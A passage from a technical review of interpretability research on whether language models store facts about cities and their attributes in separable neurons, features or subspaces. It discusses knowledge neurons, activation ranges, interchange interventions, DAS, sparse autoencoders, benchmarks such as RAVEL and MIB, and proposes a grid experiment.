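Balogh (2026) offers the most radical reading of the scores in the preprint *Darkness Visible*, claiming that the top-scoring neurons don't hold facts at all. The preprint examines the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Balogh singled out 27 of that layer's 3,072 neurons by how they fire on ordinary Wikipedia text. Some push the prediction towards common words such as "the", some suppress wrong candidates, and others track how predictable the text is. Balogh calls their role routing, meaning that they affect how the layer adjusts a prediction already formed in the residual stream.

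Balogh then scored the layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts with the method of Dai and colleagues. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to the group of 27. The number expected by chance is 20 × 27/3,072, or 0.18. The preprint gives the ratio of observed to expected as 36.5, but these numbers give about 41. Eight of the 27 were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the prompts had answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". A neuron that scores highly for nearly every fact can't distinguish one fact from another.

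When Balogh switched off the top 20 neurons, the probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh's explanation is that the answer had arrived through attention and these neurons were diluting it with common words. In a smaller test, copying the activations of the top 20 neurons between prompts about five pairs of countries changed none of the predicted capitals.

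The rise of 8 points is puzzling, because a positive score means that switching the neuron off lowers the probability. The ranking may have used the size of the scores regardless of sign, and so included neurons that lower the answer's probability, or the 20 neurons might have a different effect together than one at a time. Either way, the result is hard to compare with the 29% fall that Dai and colleagues measured in BERT, a different type of model, using about four neurons per fact that had passed the paraphrase filter.

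The overlap is also less surprising than the comparison with chance suggests. Balogh concedes that attribution scores select influential neurons and that routing neurons are influential by definition, so a fairer baseline would be higher than chance. The paraphrase filter would probably not have removed routing neurons, since a neuron that scores highly on every prompt also scores highly on every paraphrase. But in BERT, facts with different relations had almost no neurons in common, so the overlap may be specific to the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

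Balogh also tested whether the layer's other neurons could supply the answer by themselves. For 15 prompts about capitals, the right capital was never among the ten words these neurons promoted most, and its median rank was about 15,000. This is weak evidence about MLPs in general. According to Geva and colleagues, attention brings the answer to the end of the prompt, so we wouldn't expect the last MLP to supply it. Balogh accepts that middle-layer MLPs can promote the right answer.

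Routing neurons are only some of the neurons that could mislead a search for Paris. Neuron C in the example above isn't a routing neuron. It encodes that the answer is a capital, but that wouldn't help tell Paris from Madrid.

### Whether activation ranges could separate the cities

All these methods give a neuron one score for each prompt and assess the neuron as a whole. But a neuron that responds to both Paris and Madrid might respond more strongly to one of them, so its activation could identify the city. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a method called NeuronLens. Its "neurons" are residual coordinates, mostly in the second-to-last layer, and its concepts are classes of text, such as the news categories world, sports, business, and science and technology.

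They recorded each coordinate's values on texts of one class and found that the values roughly follow a bell curve. The class's range is

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of those values, and it covers almost 99% of a true bell curve. To remove a concept, they set the coordinate to zero only when its value falls inside the concept's range. They compared this with zeroing the coordinate every time.

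In GPT-2, fine-tuned to sort articles into 14 categories, zeroing half of the coordinates every time lowered accuracy by 81 points on the target category and 15 points on the others. Zeroing them only when their values fell within a given range lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, without fine-tuning and with 30% of the coordinates zeroed, accuracy on the target fell by about 99 points with either method. Accuracy on the others fell by 91 points when the coordinates were zeroed every time and by 66 when they were zeroed by range. Zeroing by range also did much less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. But it did not cleanly separate the target from the other categories, which were supposed to be unaffected and still lost 66 points.

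The amount of overlap varied just as much. In BERT, 86% of the pairs among the 14 categories overlapped by less than a quarter. For a set of emotions in Llama, only 4% of pairs did, and 42% overlapped by more than three quarters. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited, which fits BERT much better than Llama. They had fine-tuned BERT for the classification tasks, and that training may have made the classes more separate.

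They didn't test individual entities, but the formula shows how much a neuron's responses to two entities must differ to be separated. Suppose its activations on Paris and Madrid prompts have the same standard deviation. The means must be at least five standard deviations apart for the two ranges not to overlap. If they are only two apart, about 69% of the Madrid activations fall inside the Paris range, and zeroing activations in that range would disrupt the model's processing of both cities.

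A large enough gap between a neuron's activations for Paris and Madrid would distinguish the two, but Paris might still be indistinguishable from another city. In the two-neuron code, the first neuron's activation is 2 for Paris and 3 for Madrid, so a narrow range around 2 separates them, but Tokyo's activation is also 2. One neuron also can't distinguish many cities this way. If each city's activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, every range is 2.5 wide, so at most four fit between 0 and 10 without overlapping.

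The position in the prompt where the activation is measured also matters. At the end of "The capital of France is", the activation may depend on both the country and the question, so a value of 3 could mean France with one relation and Spain with another. If the prompt starts with a city's name, the question comes later and can't affect the activation at the name, so any difference between Paris and Madrid there must come from the names. But Yona and colleagues found most of their candidate entity cells in early layers, and Haider and colleagues saw the activation ranges of different concepts overlap heavily in the early layers of GPT-2.

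## Whether one fact about a city can be changed without the others

Attribution scores and activation ranges only let researchers guess what a shared unit encodes. Researchers can test this more directly by changing one fact inside the model and checking what else changes. If a researcher edits the model's internal state so that it places Paris in Japan, and the model then says that people in Paris speak Japanese, either the edit changed too much or the model doesn't represent a city's country and language separately.

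Huang and colleagues' RAVEL benchmark tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing the others. It covers the attributes of one entity at a time, so it can't show whether Paris and Madrid use different units. It also works on residual-stream coordinates, so its results don't carry over directly to MLP neurons.

### Putting part of Tokyo into Paris

An interchange intervention requires two runs of the model. In the first, the model reads a donor prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the residual stream at the last token of "Tokyo" in some layer. In the second, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher overwrites part of the vector at the last token of "Paris" in the same layer with the corresponding recorded values. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the overwritten part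 carries the continent. To test whether the continent can be changed without the language, the researcher makes the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

The inserted values come from the model's own processing of a real sentence. This is an advantage over the experiments of Yona and colleagues, who pushed single neurons far outside their normal range. But swapping only part of the vector still mixes two cities, and the result may not match any real prompt.

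Huang and colleagues give each candidate part of the vector two scores. For the country, they are:

Cause = the share of swaps after which a prompt about the country gets the donor city's answer

Iso = the share of swaps after which a prompt about another attribute keeps the original city's answer, averaged over the other attributes

The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

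A swap that changes nothing still averages about 50%, because it keeps all the other answers (Iso close to 100%) but doesn't change the target answer (Cause close to 0%). A swap that replaces everything can also average up to about 50%, with the two scores reversed. Scores therefore need to be compared with 50%, and the baseline is higher for attributes that many cities share. For example, if the donor is Madrid, the model will answer "Europe" for Paris's continent whether or not the swap worked.

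RAVEL has 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates for them. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues used 800 cities and 90 templates for which the model answered correctly 97.1% of the time, so a wrong answer after a swap is usually due to the swap rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. They tested each method on cities it had not seen in training and on familiar cities with new prompts.

### Choosing coordinates and learning directions

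The researcher still has to decide which part of the vector to swap. One option is to learn a mask, which is a list of the coordinates to overwrite. Each of Llama2-7B's 4,096 residual coordinates gets a trainable number m_i, and during training its value after the swap is

new_i = (1 − s_i) × Paris_i + s_i × Tokyo_i, with s_i = σ(m_i / T)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature T shrinks during training, which pushes each s_i towards 0 (keep the Paris value) or 1 (take the Tokyo value). Training rewards the mask when the model gives the donor's answer and penalises it for swapping many coordinates. The model's own weights stay fixed.

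A mask can only take or leave whole coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes this restriction by learning k perpendicular directions, each of which may mix all the coordinates. If these directions are the rows of a matrix W, the swap is

new = Paris + WᵀW (Tokyo − Paris)

The matrix WᵀW keeps only the part of the difference between the two cities that lies along the learned directions. In the two-neuron code for country and continent, a swap along the single direction (1, 1)/√2 changes Paris's country to Japan but leaves its continent as Europe, which no swap of whole neurons could do. A mask is the special case in which each direction lies along one coordinate, so DAS should do at least as well as a mask if training finds the best solution.

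In their original form, both methods are trained only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues also trained multi-task versions, which are trained both to change the target attribute and to keep the model's answers about the other attributes the same. The goal is a swap that changes a city's country, for example, without changing its language.

### How far the attributes came apart in Llama2-7B

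The table gives the Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over RAVEL's five entity types (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations). Each method's scores come from the layer where it worked best.

| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Coordinates chosen by a mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Coordinates chosen by a multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
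| A subspace learned by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace learned by multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

On new entities, the multi-task mask scores only a few points higher than a swap that does nothing. Swapping the whole vector scores below 50, so even a complete replacement often fails to produce the donor's answer.

Scores for cities were above the average. On new cities, the multi-task mask scored 61.8 and multi-task DAS scored 73.4. The next table splits the DAS scores for new cities into their two parts, rounded to whole percentages.

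| Attribute | Cause, DAS | Iso, DAS | Cause, multi-task DAS | Iso, multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86 | 67 | 69 | 92 |
| Country | 84 | 30 | 66 | 83 |
| Language | 74 | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| Latitude | 63 | 53 | 48 | 91 |
| Longitude | 57 | 50 | 46 | 93 |
| Timezone | 74 | 71 | 62 | 93 |

When DAS was trained only to change a city's country, it succeeded 84% of the time but preserved the city's other attributes only 30% of the time. Training it to preserve them as well raised that figure to 83% but lowered the success rate for changing the country to 66%. The multi-task mask changed the country slightly more often, at 73%, but preserved the other attributes only 59% of the time. The main advantage of rotated directions over single coordinates is therefore that editing them changes the city's other attributes less.

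The separation also improved with depth. With multi-task DAS, the model's answers about the other attributes stayed the same after a change of country about 50% of the time in layer 8 and 80% in layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. In earlier layers, the learned subspaces didn't work on new cities.

One explanation is that the model gradually moves the attributes into separate directions as it processes the name. Another is that, by layer 16, the last token of the prompt already holds some of the information it needs, so a swap at the city's name can no longer change that information. But in that case the country would also become harder to change. Agarwal's measurements in Llama-3-8B also suggest that the entity doesn't dominate the last token until around layer 20.

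### Attributes that stayed together

Huang and colleagues found that country stayed entangled with language, and latitude with longitude, under all five supervised methods they tried, but they could separate language from continent. The methods were the two kinds of mask, the two kinds of DAS, and an adversarial probe, which is used to find directions from which a classifier can read the attribute.

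Multi-task DAS could have such a failure and still get high Iso scores, because each score is an average over five other attributes. If changing the latitude always preserved four of them but preserved the longitude only 57% of the time, the average would still be 91.4%.

The most natural explanation for why a city's language changes along with its country is that the country largely determines the language. A model that represents Paris as being in Japan may infer in a later layer that people there speak Japanese. Huang and colleagues describe such knock-on changes as ripple effects that seem unavoidable. Alternatively, the model may use a single direction for both attributes, because training text rarely requires it to separate them. The swap experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the language changes under both. A city like Montreal, whose language differs from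 that of most of its country, would make a better test than Paris.

This doesn't explain the result for latitude and longitude. Neither one determines the other, and Huang and colleagues describe them as less correlated than country and continent or country and timezone. Both are numbers, though, so the swap may carry over a general signal about which number to give.

The model may not represent latitude in the same way for every city. For cities they had not seen, probes on the model's state in layer 7 recovered the continent 96% of the time and the country 78% of the time, but the latitude only 18% and the longitude 13%. For familiar cities in new prompts, they got everything right, so the state identifies a city well. If latitude is represented differently for different cities, changing a new city's latitude might require replacing much of what identifies the city, which would change its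 longitude too. This is only a conjecture. The data contains 122 latitudes and 317 longitudes, so the low scores may instead reflect how few examples of each value the probes had to learn from.

These attributes may still be separable in Llama2-7B, even though all five methods failed to separate them. The methods all look for directions, and the experiment only tested the last token of the city's name, so it could have missed an attribute that is spread over several tokens or stored in a curved way that straight directions can't capture.

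### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

A simpler experiment, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used only the country and the continent. It also tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide better units to swap. An SAE rewrites a state vector x as a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the features:

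f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_x) + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training the SAE penalises the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, as well as the total activation of the features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, but training uses no labels, such as which country a city is in. After training, they encode the states for Paris and Tokyo, copy selected feature values from Tokyo to Paris, and decode the result into a state vector.

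Chaudhary and Geiger kept 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name correctly. They paired every city with every other and with itself, for 1,600 swaps per attribute, and used 20% of these as the test set. The table shows the layer 1 results of trying to change the country while keeping the continent. The OpenAI, Apollo and Bloom SAEs are public and named after their makers. The last column shows how much of the model's knowledge of the cities remained when the researchers replaced its state with the reconstruction without swapping anything.

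| Units | Country changed (%) | Continent kept (%) | Average | Knowledge left after reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with downstream loss | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |

The country mask swapped 89% of the coordinates, so it nearly replaced the whole vector. The continent mask swapped only 12%. It kept the country 97% of the time but produced the right continent 48% of the time.

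These two masks may have separated almost nothing. Suppose a little under half of the city pairs share a continent. Swapping nearly the whole vector would then give the donor's country almost every time, but would keep the original continent only in the pairs that share one. Swapping almost nothing would keep the original country, and the continent would match the donor's only in those same pairs. Both predictions fit the scores. An average of 71 would then reflect which cities were sampled more than any separation of country and continent into different coordinates.

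DAS did far better, which shows that the information was separable in GPT-2 small even though the coordinates mixed it. Its country subspace covered 76% of the learned directions and still left the continent intact 93% of the time, so the remaining quarter was enough to preserve the continent. But the score of 94 probably overstates how well DAS works, because Chaudhary and Geiger split the swaps at random, so most or all of the test cities also appeared in training. In Llama2-7B, where the test cities were new, the best average for cities was 73.4.

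The Bloom SAE's low score is partly due to its poor reconstructions, which lost almost half the model's knowledge of the cities before anyone swapped a feature. The swap therefore had little chance of producing a right answer. It is unclear how swapping features in the Apollo SAE could give the right country 86% of the time if only 1% of the knowledge survived reconstruction. In layer 5, where the Apollo SAE preserved 84% of the knowledge, its average was still only 44, compared with 73 for the coordinates and 94 for DAS.

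### Two larger models in 2025

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers several interpretability tasks, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the continent, country and language of cities. Half of the test prompts asked for the attribute the swap was meant to change and half asked for one that should stay the same, so a swap that does nothing would again score about 50%. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer.

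| Units | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Residual coordinates (mask) | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE features (mask) | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

DAS scored highest on every attribute, and the country was the hardest to change cleanly. This makes sense if changing the country also tends to change the language and continent that go with it. A city's country is much harder to infer from its continent. The advantage of DAS over single coordinates ranged from 14 points for the continent in Gemma to 2 points for the country. Where the gap is small, a poor choice of axes can't be the only cause of the remaining entanglement, because DAS can rotate them.

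Mueller and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the attributes can be located and separated, though more weakly in Llama. The country scores support only a modest version of this claim, since even DAS gets just 14 to 17 points more than a swap that does nothing would.

### Why findings about sparse autoencoders differ

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than single coordinates. In the same year, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Knowledge Microscope* that features beat neurons by a wide margin. They also used Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the same public SAEs, Gemma Scope, but the two studies measured different things.

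Chen and colleagues removed features or knowledge neurons and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Removing features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered it by about 85% in both models, while removing knowledge neurons lowered it by 45% in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one. They also had another language model predict when each feature or neuron would be active from a description of it. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was about 0.6 for features and below 0.2 for neurons.

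Removing a feature or describing when it activates doesn't show that it carries one fact about a city without the others. Suppose a feature activates for Paris and gives access to everything the model knows about the city. Removing it would stop the model from answering "France", and "active on mentions of Paris" would describe it very well. But the feature would fail RAVEL's test, because swapping its value for another city's would change the language along with the country.

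Chen and colleagues also tested whether units respond to particular facts. For each of five relations, they collected the features and neurons associated with facts of that kind, then varied the share of such facts in a fixed set of 2,591 inputs from 0% to 100%. The features were inactive when the share was zero and became more active as it rose, while the neurons were active even at zero. This is evidence that features are more selective than neurons for kinds of facts, but a feature shared by every city in one of these relations would give the same result.

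The studies also compare features with different kinds of neurons. Chen and colleagues use MLP neurons, whereas Mueller and colleagues use entries of any hidden vector. A feature in the residual stream can capture information written by many earlier layers, but an MLP neuron contributes only what its own layer adds. This may partly explain why removing a feature had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues' method of removing features also replaces the state with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error could account for some of the drop. In GPT-2 small, such errors were sometimes large.

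The results also depend on how the features are chosen. Huang and colleagues picked SAE features by training a linear classifier to predict an attribute from them. When they swapped the features chosen for language in new cities, the other attributes were preserved 92% of the time, but the language changed only 5% of the time. The chosen features correlated with language, but the model's answer hardly depended on them. *MIB* and the GPT-2 experiment instead chose features by training a mask on the effects of the swaps.

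How researchers train the SAE also affects the result. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained end-to-end, to preserve the model's output, score notably lower on RAVEL than standard ones, even when the model predicts text about as well with either kind. It also reports that a short round of extra training raised the RAVEL scores of SAEs with ReLU activations but lowered those of SAEs that keep only the few most active features.

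More recent SAEs have better scores. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL in which a trained mask moves feature values from Tokyo to Paris. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this version to test a standard SAE with about 65,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, and reported an average Disentangle score of 0.706 over five runs. That score varied by only about 0.001 between runs, but its Cause component averaged 0.676 and varied by 0.019. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) reported a Disentangle score of 0.717 for SAEs trained on the same layer, with a Cause of 0.698 and an Iso of 0.736.

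These scores can't be compared with the 56 to 72 that Mueller and colleagues found for SAE features in the same model, because the two tests choose and weight their prompts differently. *SAEBench* is also designed to compare SAEs with one another, so its scores don't show whether features now outperform coordinates or DAS. Chanin tested other measures on artificial data with known features, but RAVEL scores can't be checked this way because RAVEL needs a real language model, whose true features nobody knows.

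### Small sets of units that switch on a task

Each swap so far replaced values at one position in one layer. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (July 2026), Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues tried very small changes spread over many layers. They changed entries of the vectors that attention heads produce at the last token, not MLP neurons or residual coordinates.

They first measured how each unit's average activation differs between prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as naming the capital of a country, and prompts with none. They multiplied this difference by a gradient to estimate how much changing the unit by that amount would help the model give the right answer, and kept the units with the largest estimates. Then they repeatedly adjusted the choice of units and the strength of each change, because units interact and the best strength for one depends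 on the activations of the others.

Intervening on 64 units, less than 0.1% of the candidates, let models perform the task without examples. On six tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, accuracy averaged 86% to 89% in Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 1% to 4% without intervention. Sets of fewer than 64 units worked much better when spread across layers than when limited to one. This could be one reason RAVEL's single-layer masks do so poorly.

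The experiment, however, makes the model name capitals in general, so the same change should work for both France and Spain. It leaves the model's information about each country as it was, so it doesn't test whether one fact can be changed separately from the others. Ernst and colleagues don't report whether the model could still answer a question about the language of France with the change in place. It might well answer "Paris", since the change pushes it towards naming capitals.

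In a separate experiment, Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma-2 9B towards 150 concepts in free text, using 256 units for each. More than 80% of these interventions included the same 81 units, and related concepts tended to share more units. They think the shared units support processes that many concepts need. Those units would be poor candidates for changing one fact on its own.

### Whether a learned subspace can mislead

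The best evidence that a city's attributes are separable comes from DAS. However, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that the model may not use the subspaces DAS finds. Swapping the values in a subspace can activate a normally dormant pathway, which makes the model behave as if a feature had changed.

For example, suppose entry a of the state records a city's country, with 1 for France and 3 for Japan, but no later layer reads it. Entry b is 0 for every city, but raising it would push later layers towards "Japan". The values of (a, b) are therefore (1, 0) for Paris and (3, 0) for Tokyo. The model gets the country of Paris in some other way.

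| What the researcher swaps | New state for Paris | Does the answer move towards "Japan"? |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (3, 0) | No, because no later layer reads a |
| b alone | (1, 0) | No, because both cities have 0 there |
| The direction (a + b)/√2 | (2, 1) | Yes, because b has risen to 1 |

The combined direction works because *a* supplies the difference between the cities and *b* supplies the effect on the output. DAS training rewards any direction that produces "Japan", so it could find this one even though the model never uses *b* to represent a country. Makelov and co-authors reported this illusion both in factual recall and in a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. They also described a subspace that did match what was already known about how the model works. They did not reject the method, but concluded that a successful swap needs supporting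 evidence.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including developers of DAS, argued that Makelov and co-authors define an illusion so broadly that even intuitive and desirable explanations qualify. A direction can be useful to the model even if later layers ignore part of it, because a network need not use everything it writes. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice were artifacts of how Makelov and co-authors had trained and evaluated their subspaces. They still credited the examples with moving the field forward.

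The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but it can't show that a particular subspace is free of them. Testing on new cities helps only against subspaces that work only on the training examples, because a dormant pathway could work just as well for cities outside the training set. A researcher could check more directly by splitting the learned direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and swapping each separately, as in the table.

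More powerful methods make the problem worse. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", along with the model's states on both prompts, and picks which tokens and subspace to swap for each pair of prompts. They report the best RAVEL results on Llama3-8B at the time, but warn that a method this flexible might inject new information into the model instead of finding what is there. For example, the second network could detect which attribute the prompt asks for, then swap everything if that is the target attribute and nothing otherwise. It would score perfectly without having separated the country from the language. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to prevent such shortcuts.

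The objection applies more to successful swaps than to failed ones. A dormant pathway can make two attributes look separable when the model doesn't keep them apart, so the score of 94 for country and continent in GPT-2 small is in some doubt. But a dormant pathway can't easily explain why country and language stayed entangled in Llama2-7B, because the supervised methods could use any pathway that would change one without the other, and none found one that did so cleanly.

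## How to test whether entity and relation information are separable

Yona and colleagues looked for entity neurons and Liu and colleagues looked for relation units, but they used different models, so their results can't show whether the same neurons encode both entities and relations. A single experiment that varies both the entity and the relation could show this.

### A grid of facts

The experiment starts from a grid with one row per city and one column per relation.

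| | Country | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | French | Europe |
| Madrid | Spain | Spanish | Europe |
| Tokyo | Japan | Japanese | Asia |

Three cities are enough to explain the test, but running it takes more, because country and language always change together in this grid. A neuron that tracks country would look the same as one that tracks language. Adding a few cities would separate the two. Toronto and Montreal are in the same country, but most people speak English in Toronto and French in Montreal. Lima shares a language with Madrid but is in a different country and on a different continent.

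The model must complete every fact in the grid correctly, in several wordings, before the search begins. If it gets any fact about a city wrong, the researcher should drop the whole city, not just the prompts with wrong answers. Otherwise the average for that city would cover fewer relations than the averages for the others.

Word order also affects the test. When a prompt begins with "Paris", neurons at that token cannot respond to the relation because the model has not read it yet, so finding that they ignore it is uninformative. In "The country of Paris is", a neuron at "Paris" can respond to the city, the relation or both. A researcher should use both word orders and record activations at the end of the city's name and at the end of the prompt.

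### Finding candidates and holding facts out

For each neuron, the researcher averages the activation over wordings to get one number a(e, r) for each city e and relation r, and splits it into four parts:

a(e, r) = m + E(e) + R(r) + I(e, r)

Here m is the average over the whole grid, E(e) is the average of the city's row minus m, and R(r) is the average of the relation's column minus m. The interaction, I(e, r), is whatever remains. A neuron that responds to Paris has a large E for Paris, and a neuron that responds to the country question has a large R for the country relation.

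The interaction identifies neurons that respond to a single fact. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on prompts about the country of Paris and 0 everywhere else in the three-by-three grid. The averages for the Paris row and the country column are both 1.33, well above the grid average of 0.44, so a search using only rows would classify it as a Paris neuron, and a search using only columns would classify it as a country neuron. The row and column averages predict an activation of 2.22 for that fact, but the actual value is 1.78 higher, which indicates that the neuron belongs to neither group.

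The researcher then tests the candidates on facts that played no part in the search. For relation neurons this means new cities, so a "country" set found on Tokyo, Lima and others must also matter for Paris and Madrid. A Paris set can't be tested on a new city, so the researcher holds out a relation instead, for example by finding the set with questions about the country and continent and testing it on the language. Both tests should also use new wordings. The search is worth repeating with a different random choice of comparison prompts. Liu and colleagues did this in preliminary runs, and the neurons they found changed little.

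### How much overlap to expect by chance

Once there is a set of neurons for Paris and another for "country", the obvious thing to do is count the neurons they have in common. Some will coincide by luck. If a researcher draws two sets of k neurons at random from N, each neuron in the first set has a probability of k/N of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

k × k/N = k²/N

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 MLP neurons, or 352,256 in all. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons would share about 26 (3,000 × 3,000 / 352,256), usually give or take about 10, so an overlap of 60 would be very unlikely by chance.

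This baseline is too low if both searches tend to find neurons in the same layers. If both sets were spread evenly over the same ten layers, they would be drawn from only 110,080 neurons, and the expected overlap would rise to 82. If one set came from the first six layers and the other from the middle of the model, the expected overlap would be zero. A fairer baseline can be calculated by multiplying the sizes of the two sets within each layer, dividing by the layer's 11,008 neurons, and adding up the results over the layers.

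Even an overlap of 500 neurons wouldn't show which information the sets share. The common neurons might respond to single facts, like the one in the example, to any question about a place, or to the end of any question. Comparisons with other sets narrow this down. If the Paris set shares as many neurons with a set for Barack Obama as with the "country" set, the common neurons probably have little to do with geography.

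Overlap between two sets of neurons also poorly predicts the effect of removing one of them. Liu and colleagues found extensive overlap between the neurons for a company's chief executive and those for its headquarters, yet switching off the chief executive set slightly improved the model's answers about headquarters. Zero overlap doesn't establish independence either, because relation neurons in later layers may depend on the output of entity neurons in earlier ones.

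### Removing one part at a time

The more direct test is to remove each set in turn and check the model on all the facts in the grid. If the two kinds of information are separable, removing the Paris set should harm the model's recall of every fact about Paris but not of facts about Madrid. Removing the "country" set should harm its answers to the country question for every city but not its answers to the language question. The test has to include the facts that should be spared, because removing a set that damages the model in general would also harm recall of every fact about Paris.

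The way a researcher removes a set of neurons affects what information is lost. Setting the Paris neurons to zero may also erase the fact that the prompt is about a city. Setting them to their average over the other cities is more precise, because the model still receives the signal for a typical city and loses only what distinguishes Paris. The "country" neurons can likewise be set to their average over the other relations.

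The next table uses invented figures to show the accuracy, in percent, that we might see under a strong version of each of the three views. The figures assume that the model answered 95% of all questions correctly beforehand.

| Set removed | Questions asked | Related cities share neurons | Paris has its own neurons | Relations are stored apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris, all relations | 35 | 10 | 30 |
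| Paris | Madrid, all relations | 45 | 94 | 40 |
| "Country" | Country, new cities | 50 | 93 | 12 |
| "Country" | Language, same cities | 52 | 94 | 92 |

In the first column of results, every city and question depends on the same crowded neurons, so any removal harms everything. In the second, the Paris neurons give access to all the facts about Paris, but no set of neurons handles "country" across cities, perhaps because attention heads do that work. In the third, the relation has its own neurons, while neighbouring cities still share theirs. The last two views can both be true, in which case entity and relation neurons would be fully separate and the figures would be about 10, 94, 12 and 92. If removing the Paris set harms only the question about Paris's country, the search has found neurons for one fact.

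Real results will be less tidy. Accuracy on the continent may stay high after the Paris set is removed because "Europe" is a good guess for any city with a European-looking name. A better measure is how far accuracy falls towards the level the model reaches with unfamiliar names, as Yona and colleagues did with probabilities. The researcher should also remove random sets of the same size, with the same number of neurons from each layer, and repeat the test with smaller and larger sets. When Liu and colleagues switched off 50,000 units for the company_hq relation, accuracy on all 12 relations approached zero, and a removal that large can't show what any of the units were for.

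### Whether the change from Paris to Madrid is always the same

The removal test can fail even when the information is separable, because it assumes each neuron belongs to one set or the other. The additivity test doesn't need that assumption. It checks whether the model's state for a city and a relation is the sum of a vector for the city and a vector for the relation. If it is, going from Paris to Madrid should change the state by the same vector under every relation. The two invented neurons below pass the additivity test.

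| | Country question | Language question |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 2) | (0, 5) |
| Madrid | (3, 3) | (2, 6) |

Replacing Paris with Madrid adds (2, 1) in both columns, and changing the question from country to language adds (−1, 3) in both rows. Each neuron responds to both the city and the question, so the set of city neurons and the set of question neurons would overlap completely, and removing either neuron would damage both kinds of information. But adding (2, 1) to a Paris state changes the city without changing the question.

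Besides additivity, separability requires the vectors for changing the city and changing the question to point in different directions. If changing the question added (4, 2) instead, the sums would still be exact, but (4, 2) is twice the change from Paris to Madrid, so a later layer couldn't distinguish a new question from two such changes of city. A method such as DAS also needs the directions to differ in order to swap the city without the question, or the question without the city.

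Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on names and roles. Their prompts stated two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. They used 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 14 settings, which also included age comparisons and biological interaction networks. Their hypothesis is that the state at a name's token is approximately

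a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s)

where n is the name and s is its place in the structure, here grandmother, mother or daughter. Plotted as points, the states for two names in two roles would form a parallelogram.

To test this, they ran two prompts with different names. One woman, say Daisy, came first in the family in the first prompt and last in the second. Subtracting Daisy's state in the first from her state in the second should cancel her name and leave the change of role. They added this difference to Alice's state in the original prompt, subtracted it from Carol's, and let the model answer questions. It answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places in the family. The test used 50 random choices of names per condition, and the same pattern appeared in most, but not all, settings and models.

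This is good evidence that models can add information about who someone is to information about how they relate to others. It doesn't establish the same for Paris and "country", because the family relationships came from the prompt and the model had no stored facts about the names that mattered to the answer. Qin and colleagues used only single-token names. They also changed whole state vectors in every layer at once, so the result doesn't show what individual neurons do.

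They also found that a model can store the two directions of a link separately. They edited the small part of what attention reads from the prompt that supplies Alice's name when an answer calls for it. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. A grid with questions only about the country of Paris could miss an asymmetry like this, so it should include reversed questions, such as which city is the capital of France.

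### Carrying a change of entity from one question to another

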